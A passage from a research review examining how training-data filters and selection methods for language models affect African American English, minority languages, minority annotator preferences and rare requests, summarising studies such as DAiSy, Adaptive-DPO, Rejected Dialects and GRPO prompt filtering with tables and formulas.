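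The blocklist result has better support. Deas and colleagues also used a tool that detects 17 grammatical features of the dialect, and all 17 were less frequent after filtering with C4's blocklist. The most common feature in the unfiltered version, leaving out a form of "be" (as in "he running"), was much rarer in the filtered one. The blocklist therefore changed which parts of the dialect a model would be trained on, as well as how much of it.

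The researchers tested the filters on three kinds of text that were definitely in the dialect: tweets, hip-hop lyrics and transcripts of conversations. Most filters scored the transcripts highest, and most scored tweets above lyrics. That is mildly reassuring, because people talk to a chatbot more as they do in conversation than as they do in tweets or lyrics. But the test included no matching transcripts in standard English, so we can't tell whether the dialect itself lowered the scores. Such transcripts are also scarce online, so even a filter that scores them highly will have few to keep.

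Much of the dialect text left in C4 poorly represents how the dialect's speakers write. The readers thought 51% of the texts with features of African American English probably didn't come from a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to come from a person, and others were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect. The readers judged 28.9% of the remaining text inappropriate for a language model to produce and 24.5% stereotypical, but they rarely agreed on which texts these were. The blocklist had lowered both rates, as its designers intended. Restoring everything it deleted would therefore bring back offensive text and imitations along with ordinary writing.

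### Six languages in one training run

Languages are easier to study than dialects because standard tools can label them. In their work on DAiSy, the pretraining selector described earlier, Fan and Jaggi tested how utility scores affect the balance between languages. They trained small models on Chinese, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish web text, with 33.6 billion tokens per run. They compared DAiSy with uniform sampling, a random baseline that most studies of filters lack.

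DAiSy's first target set consisted of exam-style questions, balanced across all six languages. The pool of documents had the languages in their natural proportions, and DAiSy kept roughly the top sixteenth. About 80% of the tokens it selected were Chinese. The paper gives the natural share of Chinese as 50.1%, although its token counts for the pool work out at 39%. On either figure, selection greatly increased the share of the largest language, even though the target was balanced.

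Loss on held-out text improved steadily only for Chinese, and got much worse for the other five languages. Compared with uniform sampling, selection slightly lowered average loss on the exam questions, from 3.526 to 3.500, but raised loss on ordinary web text from 2.879 to 3.390. That increase means that the model gave the correct next token about 40% less probability, on a geometric average. A developer who looked only at the exam questions would have concluded that selection had helped a little.

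Fan and Jaggi also tried a simpler selector, which converts each document into a list of numbers called an embedding and picks the documents whose embeddings are closest to the target's average. The table shows the losses for both selectors with three targets, where lower is better.

| Target and incoming text | Selection | Chinese share of training tokens | Loss on exam questions | Loss on ordinary web text |
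|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions, no target | Uniform | 50.1% (39% by token counts) | 3.526 | 2.879 |
| Exam questions, natural proportions | DAiSy | About 80% | 3.500 | 3.390 |
| Exam questions, natural proportions | Similarity | 17.6% | 3.517 | 2.998 |
| High-quality web text, natural proportions | DAiSy | 25–30% | 3.244 | 3.124 |
| High-quality web text, natural proportions | Similarity | 0.1% | 3.607 | 3.473 |
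| Equal proportions, no target | Uniform | 16.7% | 3.443 | 2.824 |
| Both targets, equal proportions | DAiSy | 15.4% rising to 31.5% | 3.185 | 3.072 |
| Both targets, equal proportions | Similarity | 1.1% | 3.626 | 3.242 |

With high-quality web text as the target, DAiSy sampled the languages much more evenly, taking 25–30% of its tokens from Chinese and around 20% each from Spanish and German. Loss on the exam questions was 0.28 lower than with uniform sampling. The same scoring method can greatly increase one language's share of the training data or reduce it, depending on the target.

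The similarity selector shifted its selection away from Chinese in every setting. When the incoming data contained the six languages in equal proportions, it took 48% of its tokens from Portuguese, and only Portuguese improved steadily. This may be because four of the six are closely related Romance languages, which would pull the target's average embedding towards them and away from Chinese.

It is less clear why DAiSy favoured Chinese when the target was balanced. As the earlier comparison of skill tests showed, equal numbers of target examples don't guarantee equal influence. Differences in gradient size between languages may also have contributed, and so may the lack of feedback on documents DAiSy doesn't select.

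Drawing equally from the six languages, instead of in natural proportions, requires no scoring and takes the least compute of the interventions in the table. It lowered the loss on both the exam questions and ordinary web text. But both selectors later unbalanced the mix, even when it started with equal proportions.

Fan and Jaggi ran each setting once, with a model of about 240 million parameters, so small differences in loss mean little. Accuracy on one of the two exam sets stayed near 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The shifts in language shares are too large to be noise, but larger models might share more between languages, so the shifts might harm their performance less. All six languages have hundreds of millions of documents in the pool, so the experiment doesn't cover languages that are scarce online.

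### The same text in two dialects

Scores like DAiSy's compare the gradient of a candidate document with the gradient of the target. Yang (2026) found in *The Dialect Tax* that texts with the same meaning in different dialects often don't have similar gradients, so these scores may not work across dialects.

Yang took reasoning problems written in both standard American English and African American English, and computed the gradient for each version on nine base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The gradients for the two versions of the same problem had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. The gradients for the two versions were less similar than those for the unrelated problems in every model and for every type of problem.

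By these figures, if a developer wants data that will help with a particular problem in standard English, a different problem in standard English would usually score higher than the same problem in African American English. If the scores in each dialect have a standard deviation of 0.10, the value Yang found for unrelated standard texts, the gap is about two standard deviations. Keeping the higher-scoring half of a pool that is 99% standard English would then retain about 1.4% of the African American English texts, even if all of them had the same content as the target, compared with 50% if the half were chosen at random.

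This calculation is a projection, since Yang didn't select data or train a model. It applies most directly to scores based on the cosine, such as those in LESS. A score that also includes gradient length could give the dialect higher scores, but the dialect gradients would have to be about 1.6 times as long to close the gap. In instruction tuning, the loss usually covers only the response, so a question in dialect with a standard answer might produce a smaller difference. The "unrelated" problems came from the same benchmark and shared its style, which probably made their gradients more alike than those of two random web pages.

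In Yang's comparison, randomly deleting 15% of the characters in a standard text gave a similarity of 0.36 with the original, almost the same as rewriting it in African American English. A gradient score may therefore be unable to distinguish a dialect from corrupted text. All nine models also had a higher loss on the dialect versions, by an average of 0.56, so a filter that discards text for being hard to predict would tend to discard dialect text too.

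The differences weren't due to a change in meaning. A separate text-comparison model gave tweets in African American English and their standard rewrites a similarity of 0.92, compared with about 0.41 for unrelated texts. Instruction-tuned models also solved about 3 percentage points fewer of the problems when the questions were in African American English. Translating the standard questions or adding random typing errors reduced the share solved by no more than 1.2 points. These results show that dialect speakers get worse answers, but they don't separate the effect of data selection from the effect of having too little dialect text before selection.

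### When filtering keeps every language's share

Filtering can also help speakers of languages other than English. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) extended two English classifiers, including the educational classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, to more than 100 languages. They translated about 5 million web documents into English, scored the translations with both classifiers, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text.

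An English standard of quality might favour text about English-speaking countries, so the researchers tested regional knowledge with a benchmark called INCLUDE. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on English and 20 other languages, using either unfiltered text or the 10% that a classifier ranked highest in each language. Average accuracy on INCLUDE was 28.2% with unfiltered text, and 29.1% and 29.4% with text chosen by the two adapted classifiers. On a broader knowledge test, filtering raised accuracy from 27.4% to as much as 29.9%.

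They also compared the adapted educational classifier with one that other researchers had built from multilingual data. On INCLUDE, models trained separately on Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese averaged 36.0% with the adapted classifier and 35.3% with the multilingual one. On a test of cultural knowledge, models with 8 billion parameters scored 61.6% and 61.4% respectively. Scores on the questions about France were lower with the adapted classifier (57.1% against 64.3%), but those figures are consistent with 8 and 9 correct answers out of 14. The overall score was 59.3% with a version of the classifier trained only on English documents, so including other languages in its training may matter.

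These results suggest that a quality standard developed for English need not harm other languages. They are plausible for a language whose web text is mostly spam, keyword lists or bad translations, because deleting the worst of it leaves a better sample. The conclusion is less certain for the smallest languages, because Sabolčec and colleagues had too few benchmarks to measure a trained model's performance in them and checked only whether the classifier's scores looked sensible.

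In the six-language runs, the researchers kept the top 10% within each language and preserved the original proportions, so filtering couldn't reduce any language's share, which is the main danger. This probably matters in practice, since the classifier gave lower scores to languages missing from its training data. A single cut-off for all languages would have removed more of their text, even where the classifier ranked the documents within each language sensibly.

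Preserving each language's share of the data doesn't protect its dialects. FineWeb-Edu is entirely English, yet the educational classifier seems to have removed nearly all the African American English. A developer could set a quota for each dialect too, but the native speakers' judgements of C4 suggest that current tools can't label dialects reliably enough for this.

Filtering that improves test scores can also make a model worse at everyday language. Fan and Jaggi used the educational classifier from this study to select high-quality text in the six languages, then trained one model on a uniform sample of it. Compared with the model trained on unfiltered text, its loss was 0.25 lower on the exam questions but 0.43 higher on ordinary web text. The casual writing that such a filter removes may be closer to how many people phrase their requests.

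### Multilingual alignment data

Very little of this research concerns alignment data, but two recent methods select multilingual instruction data. *LangGPS* (2025) first filters examples by how clearly a model's internal representations separate one language from another, then applies an ordinary selection method to the rest. *M-DaQ* (2025) selects high-quality examples that vary in meaning. Both aim to improve multilingual instruction tuning, not to determine whether an ordinary utility score would remove a small language or dialect from a mixed dataset.

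The pretraining results may not carry over directly to instruction tuning. Instruction datasets are much smaller, so filtering can more easily leave a language with only a handful of examples. But a model that has already learned a language in pretraining may need few examples to follow instructions in it.

Instruction tuning may not undo the effects of pretraining data selection either. Fan and Jaggi tuned several of their larger English models on a public instruction dataset for up to five passes. When questions were in chat format, the models pretrained on DAiSy's selections stayed 2.0 to 4.8 points ahead of the uniformly trained model throughout. If a benefit from pretraining selection can last through tuning, a weakness in a neglected language might too, though Fan and Jaggi didn't run this test on the multilingual models.

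## What happens to minority preferences when preference data are filtered?

Two people can read the same pair of responses carefully and make opposite choices that each reflect what they want. An agreement score alone doesn't show whether an unusual choice is a sincere minority preference or a misclick, so the harm from filtering depends on how many of the unusual choices are mistakes and on whether the developer has other evidence to tell them apart.

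### How many dissenting votes are mistakes?

In the earlier example, where 5% of annotators preferred short answers and everyone misclicked 5% of the time, half of the dissenting votes were genuine. That proportion depends on the size of the minority. If a share m of annotators prefer the less popular response and the misclick rate is e, the genuine share of the votes for it is

m(1 − e) / [m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e]

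At the same misclick rate, 88% of dissenting votes are genuine when the minority makes up 28% of annotators, but only 16% are when it makes up 1%. The smallest minorities are therefore worst off, because most votes that look like theirs are errors. Deleting all the dissenting votes makes the labels more accurate, but it also removes nearly all the evidence of what these groups want.

Much of the disagreement seems to be genuine. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples. Error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements, so deleting every disputed example would discard at least three cases of ambiguity or real difference for each mistake. Most major public datasets give only one label per comparison, so researchers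 who use them can't tell whether anyone disagreed.

### Adaptive-DPO and the randomly flipped label

*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adaptive-DPO, a method that gives suspected minority labels less weight. It was designed for image generators, which can learn from comparisons much as language models do. An annotator sees two pictures made from the same prompt and picks the better one.

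The researchers count both errors and what they call "valid but niche preferences", which arise from personal taste, culture or style, as minority samples to suppress. They showed 25 people two illustrations of a girl who used to be a cat, and 18 preferred the left one. The dataset records the right one as the winner, so its label matches the preference of 7 people, or 28%.

The method starts with ℓ(x), which measures how much more strongly the model favours the labelled winner than it did before preference training. It computes ℓ for M versions of the model, consisting of the current one and running averages of earlier ones. Then

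c(x) = 1 − (1/M) Σ σ(ρℓₘ(x))

s(x) = the variance of ℓₘ(x) across the versions

u(x) = s(x) · c(x)

w(x) = 1 / (1 + k·u(x))

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ρ and k are constants. The disagreement term c is near 0 when the versions favour the labelled winner and near 1 when they favour the other picture. The instability term s is large when the versions differ. The weight w multiplies the example's loss.

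The researchers used k = 10 for the smaller of their two generators. At that setting, a label with c = 0.1 and s = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.83, while one with c = 0.9 and s = 0.5 gets 0.18. An annotator who misclicked and one who meant the choice would both get 0.18 if their labels were equally unexpected given the model's predictions. The paper calls the two terms "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but neither uses any information about annotators.

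Because the method multiplies the terms, steady disagreement lowers a label's weight only slightly. With c = 0.9 and s = 0.02, the weight is 0.85. Labels that the model is just learning to reject probably lose the most weight, since the current version then differs most from the earlier ones. Those labels then have less influence on what the model learns next.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues randomly reversed some labels and trained the smaller generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows its average score from ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people like. Before preference training, the generator scored −0.15.

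| Labels reversed | Ordinary preference training | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

The method clearly handles random errors well. But a randomly reversed label doesn't reflect anyone's preference, so ignoring it harms nobody. Real minority choices also form patterns, since the same people make them repeatedly, often about the same kinds of picture, and a model could learn these patterns if the labels weren't down-weighted. The researchers acknowledge that real minority labels are distributed differently from random ones, so they also trained on the original data.

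The first row of the table shows a large improvement on that data. But ImageReward and the other three automatic scores in the study estimate how good a picture looks in general, so a generator that ignored the tastes of the 7 people in 25 could still score well. The study doesn't report whether sincere minority choices kept more weight than mistakes did, or whether the people who made those choices liked the resulting pictures. A researcher could find out by asking annotators to repeat some comparisons, checking the weights on the choices they made again, and asking whether they like the new pictures.

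Robust-DPO, an existing method for handling random label errors, scored only 0.20 on the original data, which makes this gap more worrying. Zhang and colleagues conclude that methods for noisy labels don't solve the minority problem in real datasets. If so, some of Adaptive-DPO's gain may have come from suppressing sincere choices. Zhang and colleagues think the problem is smaller for text, which they expect people to judge by simple criteria such as length and accuracy, but the figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 suggest otherwise.

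### Annotators who contradict themselves

The best argument for filtering is that many recorded preferences aren't stable. In their 2026 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, 136 of 683 near-identical pairs had ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

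In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts, some of which differed only in wording. In one in six cases, a person's ratings of two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers examined 44 contradictions in PRISM where the text was identical. They classed 25 as answers with no real opinion behind them and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. In one of the 14, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model was rated both 87 and 54. Training on the "Hello" ratings as if they expressed a value would not help anyone in the majority or a minority.

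Asking each question twice can also separate sincere minority votes from misclicks. If the developer in the short-answer example does this and keeps a vote for the short answer only when the person makes it both times, about 95% of the surviving votes are sincere, up from 50%. The minority keeps 90% of its votes. This assumes that misclicks are independent. It also doubles the cost of labelling, though a developer could repeat only a sample of questions to identify unreliable annotators.

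Even this filter can change whose views count. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as bias from unstable answers. The scale could also explain part of it, because someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic and ideological traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't remove an entire group. The researchers leave open whether the filter would produce a better reward model.

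### Keeping the attentive users

Developers who collect preferences from ordinary users can't easily ask them the same question twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user one response from a strong model and one from a weaker model. They assume that

P(user picks the stronger model's response) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is the rate at which people in general prefer the stronger model and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 74%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, someone with η = 0.2 does so 55% of the time, and someone who clicks at random does so 50% of the time. The method estimates η from each user's record of choices and removes the users with the lowest estimates.

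Cai and Li tested filtering on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each, and kept the 80% who seemed most attentive. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining data and measured how often its answers beat those of the same model before preference training. With one set of prompts, filtering raised this win rate from 63% to 67% for one mixture of users and from 58% to 64% for another. With another set of prompts, it rose from 67% to 73% and from 67% to 68%.

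In another version of the experiment, both responses came from the same model. The users' choices then contained no information about attentiveness, so the filter amounted to random deletion. The win rate was 59% with or without the filter, which suggests that the gains elsewhere depended on which users the method removed.

However, none of the simulated users had unusual tastes. All the attentive choices came from a reward model, and the rest were coin flips. A real user might read carefully but like the weaker model's plain, short answers and pick them 60% of the time. Fitting this behaviour would require a negative η, but the formula's minimum is 0, so the method would group this user with the random clickers and delete all their choices. Cai and Li suggest clustering users when their prompts differ. Clustering by taste might also protect a minority if it was large enough to form a cluster.

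### Dropping the comparisons that models find hard

Developers can also filter comparisons by difficulty, without any information about the annotators. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split a preference dataset in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to predict the choices in the other half. They did this three times with different splits and averaged the losses for each comparison. Then they trained on only the 50% of comparisons that the models predicted best.

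On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral 7B had a win rate of 12.5% when trained on all the data and 28.9% when trained on the easier half. For Llama 3 8B, the win rate rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. Training on the easier half encouraged longer answers, which such judges tend to favour. After correction for length, the gains were 12.0 percentage points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. The main comparison did not test a random half of the data, but in separate runs on four models, easy comparisons consistently gave better results than randomly ordered ones.

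A minority preference should look difficult by this measure, because models trained on other people's choices will predict the opposite choice. But most of the difficult comparisons probably didn't have labels that went against what people usually choose, whether through error or taste. If they had, reversing the labels should have raised a score based on general preferences. When the researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, the results didn't improve.

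Gao and colleagues conclude that the hard comparisons exceeded the models' abilities. In support of this, a model with 3 billion parameters did best when 64% of the data was kept, while one with 14 billion did best with 81%. Developers of today's much larger models might therefore gain less from this filter, or need to discard less data.

A small group could still lose nearly all its comparisons without visibly affecting these results. The experiments couldn't have detected this, because GPT-4 labelled the main dataset, UltraFeedback, so it contains no human minority's preferences. They do show that an average can hide a loss in one area. Mistral's accuracy on grade-school maths was 30.4% after training on all the data and 14.5% after training on the easier half. When 60% of the data was kept, it was 28.6%. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the researchers also blame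 the removal of hard examples, many of them mathematical. Maths accuracy also fell on the other three models, by between 0.8 and 6.1 points.

### Keeping the disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested the effect of keeping disagreement among raters instead of removing it. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses that a model with no safety filtering had written to prompts about gender. Each of the 1,761 responses had roughly three raters, who disagreed in about 85% of cases. The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets and used each to fine-tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then rated the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1.

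| How the training set handled disagreement | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 1.5 times as much as majority voting did and six times as much as requiring consensus. They conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information about safety.

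The poor result for consensus may come mostly from having less data. The full set has 5,475 toxicity ratings, but if raters were unanimous on about 15% of the responses, the consensus set covers only around 260 responses. The study describes no random subset of that size. The comparison between averaging and majority voting is fairer because both start from the same responses. Averaging reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority voting, probably because it still reflects some of the disagreement. If two people rate a response's toxicity 1 out of 5 and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 1, while the average rounds to 2.

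The outcome was also average toxicity according to one AI judge. It doesn't tell us whether the people who had been outvoted preferred the resulting models. Another experiment in the study comes closer to this question. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on the same number of men's ratings, by 0.035, so a filter that removed more of one group's ratings could change how a model behaves. (Researchers have also developed training methods to protect minority preferences, but this study changed only the data.)

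Ali and colleagues had already removed about a quarter of the people they recruited, for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving the same rating on every question. Their results are therefore consistent with the case for removing careless annotators. They suggest that a developer should screen people for attention without comparing their answers to the majority's, and then keep the disagreement among those who pass.

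### When a reward model selects the data

Human votes are expensive, so developers often use a reward model to choose which responses or comparisons to keep. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 comparisons in standard American English and on versions that software had converted into African American English. On average, the models picked the better response about 78% of the time in standard English and 74% in the dialect versions. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

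Some of the errors concerned safety. One model correctly preferred the refusal when a user asked for a partner's phone PIN in standard English, but preferred the response that gave the PIN when the same exchange was in dialect.

All 17 models also scored the standard version of a converted text above the dialect version, and they favoured standard English replies even when the prompt was in dialect. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models significantly favoured standard English, nine favoured the dialect and two showed no clear preference. Those texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models aren't designed to score. The converted texts have the right format but can sound unnatural, so some of the bias may be against odd phrasing rather than dialect. Yang's finding that language models predict dialect text less well is consistent with either explanation.

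The effect on data selection depends on how a developer uses the scores. Suppose a developer has two equally good replies to each prompt in African American English, one in dialect and one in standard English, and keeps the one with the higher score. If the reported effect sizes are relative to the spread of the paired differences, and those differences are normally distributed, a developer using the median reward model would keep the standard reply about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. Some users may prefer that outcome. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. But the selection would favour standard English for all speakers of the dialect, including any who prefer replies in dialect.

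A developer might instead delete every comparison on which the reward model contradicts the human label. If the labels are right, 74% of the dialect comparisons and 78% of the standard ones would remain. A dialect that made up 1% of the data would fall to 0.95%, a change that few people would notice. But the deleted comparisons are the ones that could have corrected the reward model's mistakes, so a new reward model trained on the rest would probably repeat them.

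Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the datasets used to train reward models, which may partly explain the lower accuracy. The original weakness would then come from missing data rather than from selection. But once the reward model filters the next dataset, its mistakes cause further data loss. Collecting more comparisons from dialect speakers would then help less than it should, because the filter would delete about a quarter of those comparisons, including every one that the reward model judged wrongly.

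## Do models handle unusual requests worse after data selection?

There is less evidence on unusual requests than on dialects. Selecting instruction-tuning data by quality has improved performance less on difficult prompts than on ordinary ones, and has sometimes reduced it on the difficult ones. Reinforcement learning can make a model's rarer correct solutions less likely even without data selection, and some prompt filters probably make this worse. But researchers have nearly always measured difficulty rather than rarity, and a difficult request may be common.

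### Hard prompts after selecting for quality

The most useful test is in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023), where Bukharin, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on small subsets of each of five instruction datasets, which ranged from 15,000 to 1.3 million examples. They compared subsets of the same size chosen at random, by highest quality score, and by their own method, QDIT, which combines the quality score with a bonus for examples that make the subset more representative of the full dataset.

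Two measures capture performance on hard prompts. For the win score, Claude 2 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the whole Alpaca dataset, on the tenth of test prompts with the lowest reward scores. A win score of 1 means equal wins and losses. The other measure is each model's average reward score on its own worst tenth of prompts.

| Dataset | Win score: random | Quality | QDIT | Reward score: random | Quality | QDIT |
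|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 1.074 | 1.175 | 1.280 | 2.620 | 3.405 | 3.497 |
| Mixed | 0.940 | 0.989 | 0.973 | 2.260 | 2.973 | 3.054 |
| LMSYS | 1.057 | 1.052 | 1.149 | 2.575 | 3.391 | 3.551 |
| Alpaca | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.924 | 2.105 | 2.306 | 2.513 |
| Dolly | 0.632 | 0.681 | 0.742 | 1.474 | 2.082 | 2.229 |

Compared with random selection, quality selection lowered the win score on two of the five datasets but raised the reward score on all five. One likely reason is that, on every dataset except Alpaca, Bukharin and colleagues chose the high-quality examples with a reward model and apparently used the same reward model to score the results. Training on answers that a reward model rates highly teaches a model to write more answers like them, so its reward score can rise even on prompts where Claude 2 judges the answers to be no better than before.

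Alpaca fits this explanation. ChatGPT had rated the quality of its examples, so the reward model wasn't used to select them. The reward score on the worst prompts rose by only 0.20 on Alpaca, compared with 0.61 to 0.82 on the other datasets, and the win score fell. However, Alpaca differs from the other datasets in more than which model rated its examples. The two scores are also calculated differently. The win score depends on the rival model's answers as well, and the worst tenth for the reward score can contain different prompts for each model.

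The two drops in the win score are weak evidence by themselves, because the one on LMSYS is tiny and a tenth of a test set contains few prompts. The averages across all five datasets are more informative. Quality selection raised the win score by 0.058 on all prompts but by 0.027, about half as much, on the hardest tenth. QDIT raised it by 0.097 on all prompts and by 0.087 on the hardest tenth.

Bukharin and colleagues blame the loss of variety. In one example, a test prompt asked for help with creating a short video. The closest example in the quality-selected data had nothing to do with videos, and the model trained on that data repeated the user's requirements back. The QDIT subset included a request for a short video on nutrition, and the model trained on it gave useful suggestions. In all their experiments, the QDIT subsets covered the test prompts better than the quality-selected subsets.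 This is close to what one would expect for rare requests, because handling them well depends on a few similar training examples surviving selection.

Quality selection could also damage a particular skill while barely changing the average score. On DROP, which tests counting and arithmetic over a passage of text, the model trained on a random part of UltraChat scored 26.2, and the one trained on a quality-selected part scored 17.0. The average over six benchmarks fell only from 50.8 to 50.2. With Alpaca, the DROP score fell from 26.3 to 19.6. But with Dolly and the mixed dataset, quality selection raised the DROP score by six or seven points, so the effect depends heavily on the dataset.

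The newer instruction-tuning comparisons described earlier mostly report averages over whole benchmarks, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this test on prompts chosen because they are rare. The hardest tenth of prompts in this test is only a proxy for rare ones, since a prompt may also get a low reward score because it is ambiguous or because the reward model gives low scores to any honest answer to it.

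### Prompts that give no signal

In reinforcement learning, the usual utility score for a prompt is its pass rate, the share of the model's attempts that are correct. The most common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G responses to each prompt and gives response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

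Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

Suppose that each response is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All G are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance that the prompt contributes is

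1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight responses per visit, a prompt that the model solves half the time has a 99% chance of producing a signal, compared with 7.7% for a prompt that it solves one time in a hundred. The harder prompt would need about 13 visits, on average, to produce a signal once.

Dropping a group with no contrast therefore does little harm by itself. The harm can come from stricter rules. Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, use a prompt only if at least half of its eight responses are wrong and at least one is right. The strict filter from *DataFlex-RL*, described at the start, requires two or three correct responses out of five. The chances of keeping a prompt for one update are:

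| True pass rate | Any contrast, 8 responses | ReNCE rule, 8 responses | Two or three correct of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 57% | 57% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 99% | 63% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 57% | 0.5% | 8.1% |

The ReNCE rule removes most of the easy prompts and none of the hard ones. If unusual requests are the ones a model usually gets wrong, this rule should increase their share of the updates. The strict rule should reduce it, because a prompt with a 50% pass rate is nearly eight times as likely to survive as one with a 10% pass rate. If the rule required only one right and one wrong answer among five responses, the first prompt would be just 2.3 times as likely to survive.

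It also matters whether a removed prompt can return. Zhang and Stratos permanently remove a prompt once the model solves it more than 80% of the time, but keep prompts it never solves. This seems sensible, because a prompt that is useless now may become useful as the model improves. *Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each prompt changed the model and found that many prompts moved between high, low and zero usefulness during training. Its method, HIVE, lowers a prompt's score each time all the responses to it get the same reward, but never below 0.01, so a hard prompt always has some chance of being tried again.

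A comparison by Wu and colleagues suggests that a less flexible filter can reduce accuracy. Pre-filter, a baseline evidently fixed before training, generated about as many responses as GRESO, which keeps updating its estimates from past rewards. Across five models, Pre-filter's average accuracy on six maths tests was 1.2 to 9.4 points lower than GRESO's. A third method, which predicts difficulty with an auxiliary model, did about as badly as Pre-filter on several of the models, so out-of-date scores can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues don't report whether the lost accuracy was on unusual problems.

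*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) provides more direct evidence against discarding prompts that a model seems unable to solve. It used reinforcement learning to improve factual recall. It sorted the training questions by how easily the model could answer them beforehand, then trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from each group. The strongest training signal came from facts that the model rarely recalled, including some it had seemed unable to recall in 128 attempts.

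If a model answers a question correctly one time in 200, there is a 53% chance that 128 attempts will all miss. But if training returns to the question 100 times, with eight attempts each time, the chance of at least one correct answer is 98%, and training can then make that answer more likely. A filter based on a single early test in which every attempt missed would have deleted the question. Developers have a reason to delete some of these questions, since a question with a wrong reference answer also looks unsolvable.

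### How rare correct solutions disappear

A model can lose its rarer ways of solving a prompt even when the prompt is kept in the training data. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. After GRPO training, the model did much better than the original when each had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse at the largest numbers of attempts, which went up to 512.

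To find out why, the researchers ranked the sampled proofs of each theorem by their probability under the original model. Training usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely. It almost never did so for the least likely correct proofs, even though they received the same reward. The formula doesn't require this difference, and He and colleagues suspect a bias in the optimiser.

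Their remedy is to give a correct proof a slightly smaller reward if the model was already likely to produce it. If a theorem has 32 attempts, a correct proof gets a reward of about 0.75 if it is the most likely of them and almost 1 if it is the least likely. An incorrect proof still gets 0. They also tried making more than one round of updates on each batch. The algorithm limits how much one batch can raise the probability of any response, so once the common proofs reach the limit, the later rounds mainly affect the rare ones.

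| Training | Theorems solved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two rounds of updates | 8,008 |
| Reward for unlikely proofs | 8,023 |
| Both | 8,065 |

The last three versions also had a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. This limited the damage but didn't substantially improve results when the researchers tested it alone. With two rounds of updates, the new reward added just 57 theorems. It also slightly lowered accuracy when the model had only one or two attempts. The researchers had already limited the training set to theorems solved by an earlier search that took a lot of computation, so the experiment can't show what happens to problems outside that set.

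A rare solution can also vanish because no attempt happens to contain it. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens during an update. Let μ be the chance that a response is correct and τ the chance that it belongs to some rare set of correct solutions. With N responses, the chance that the prompt contributes to training but the rare set is missing from the group is

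(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

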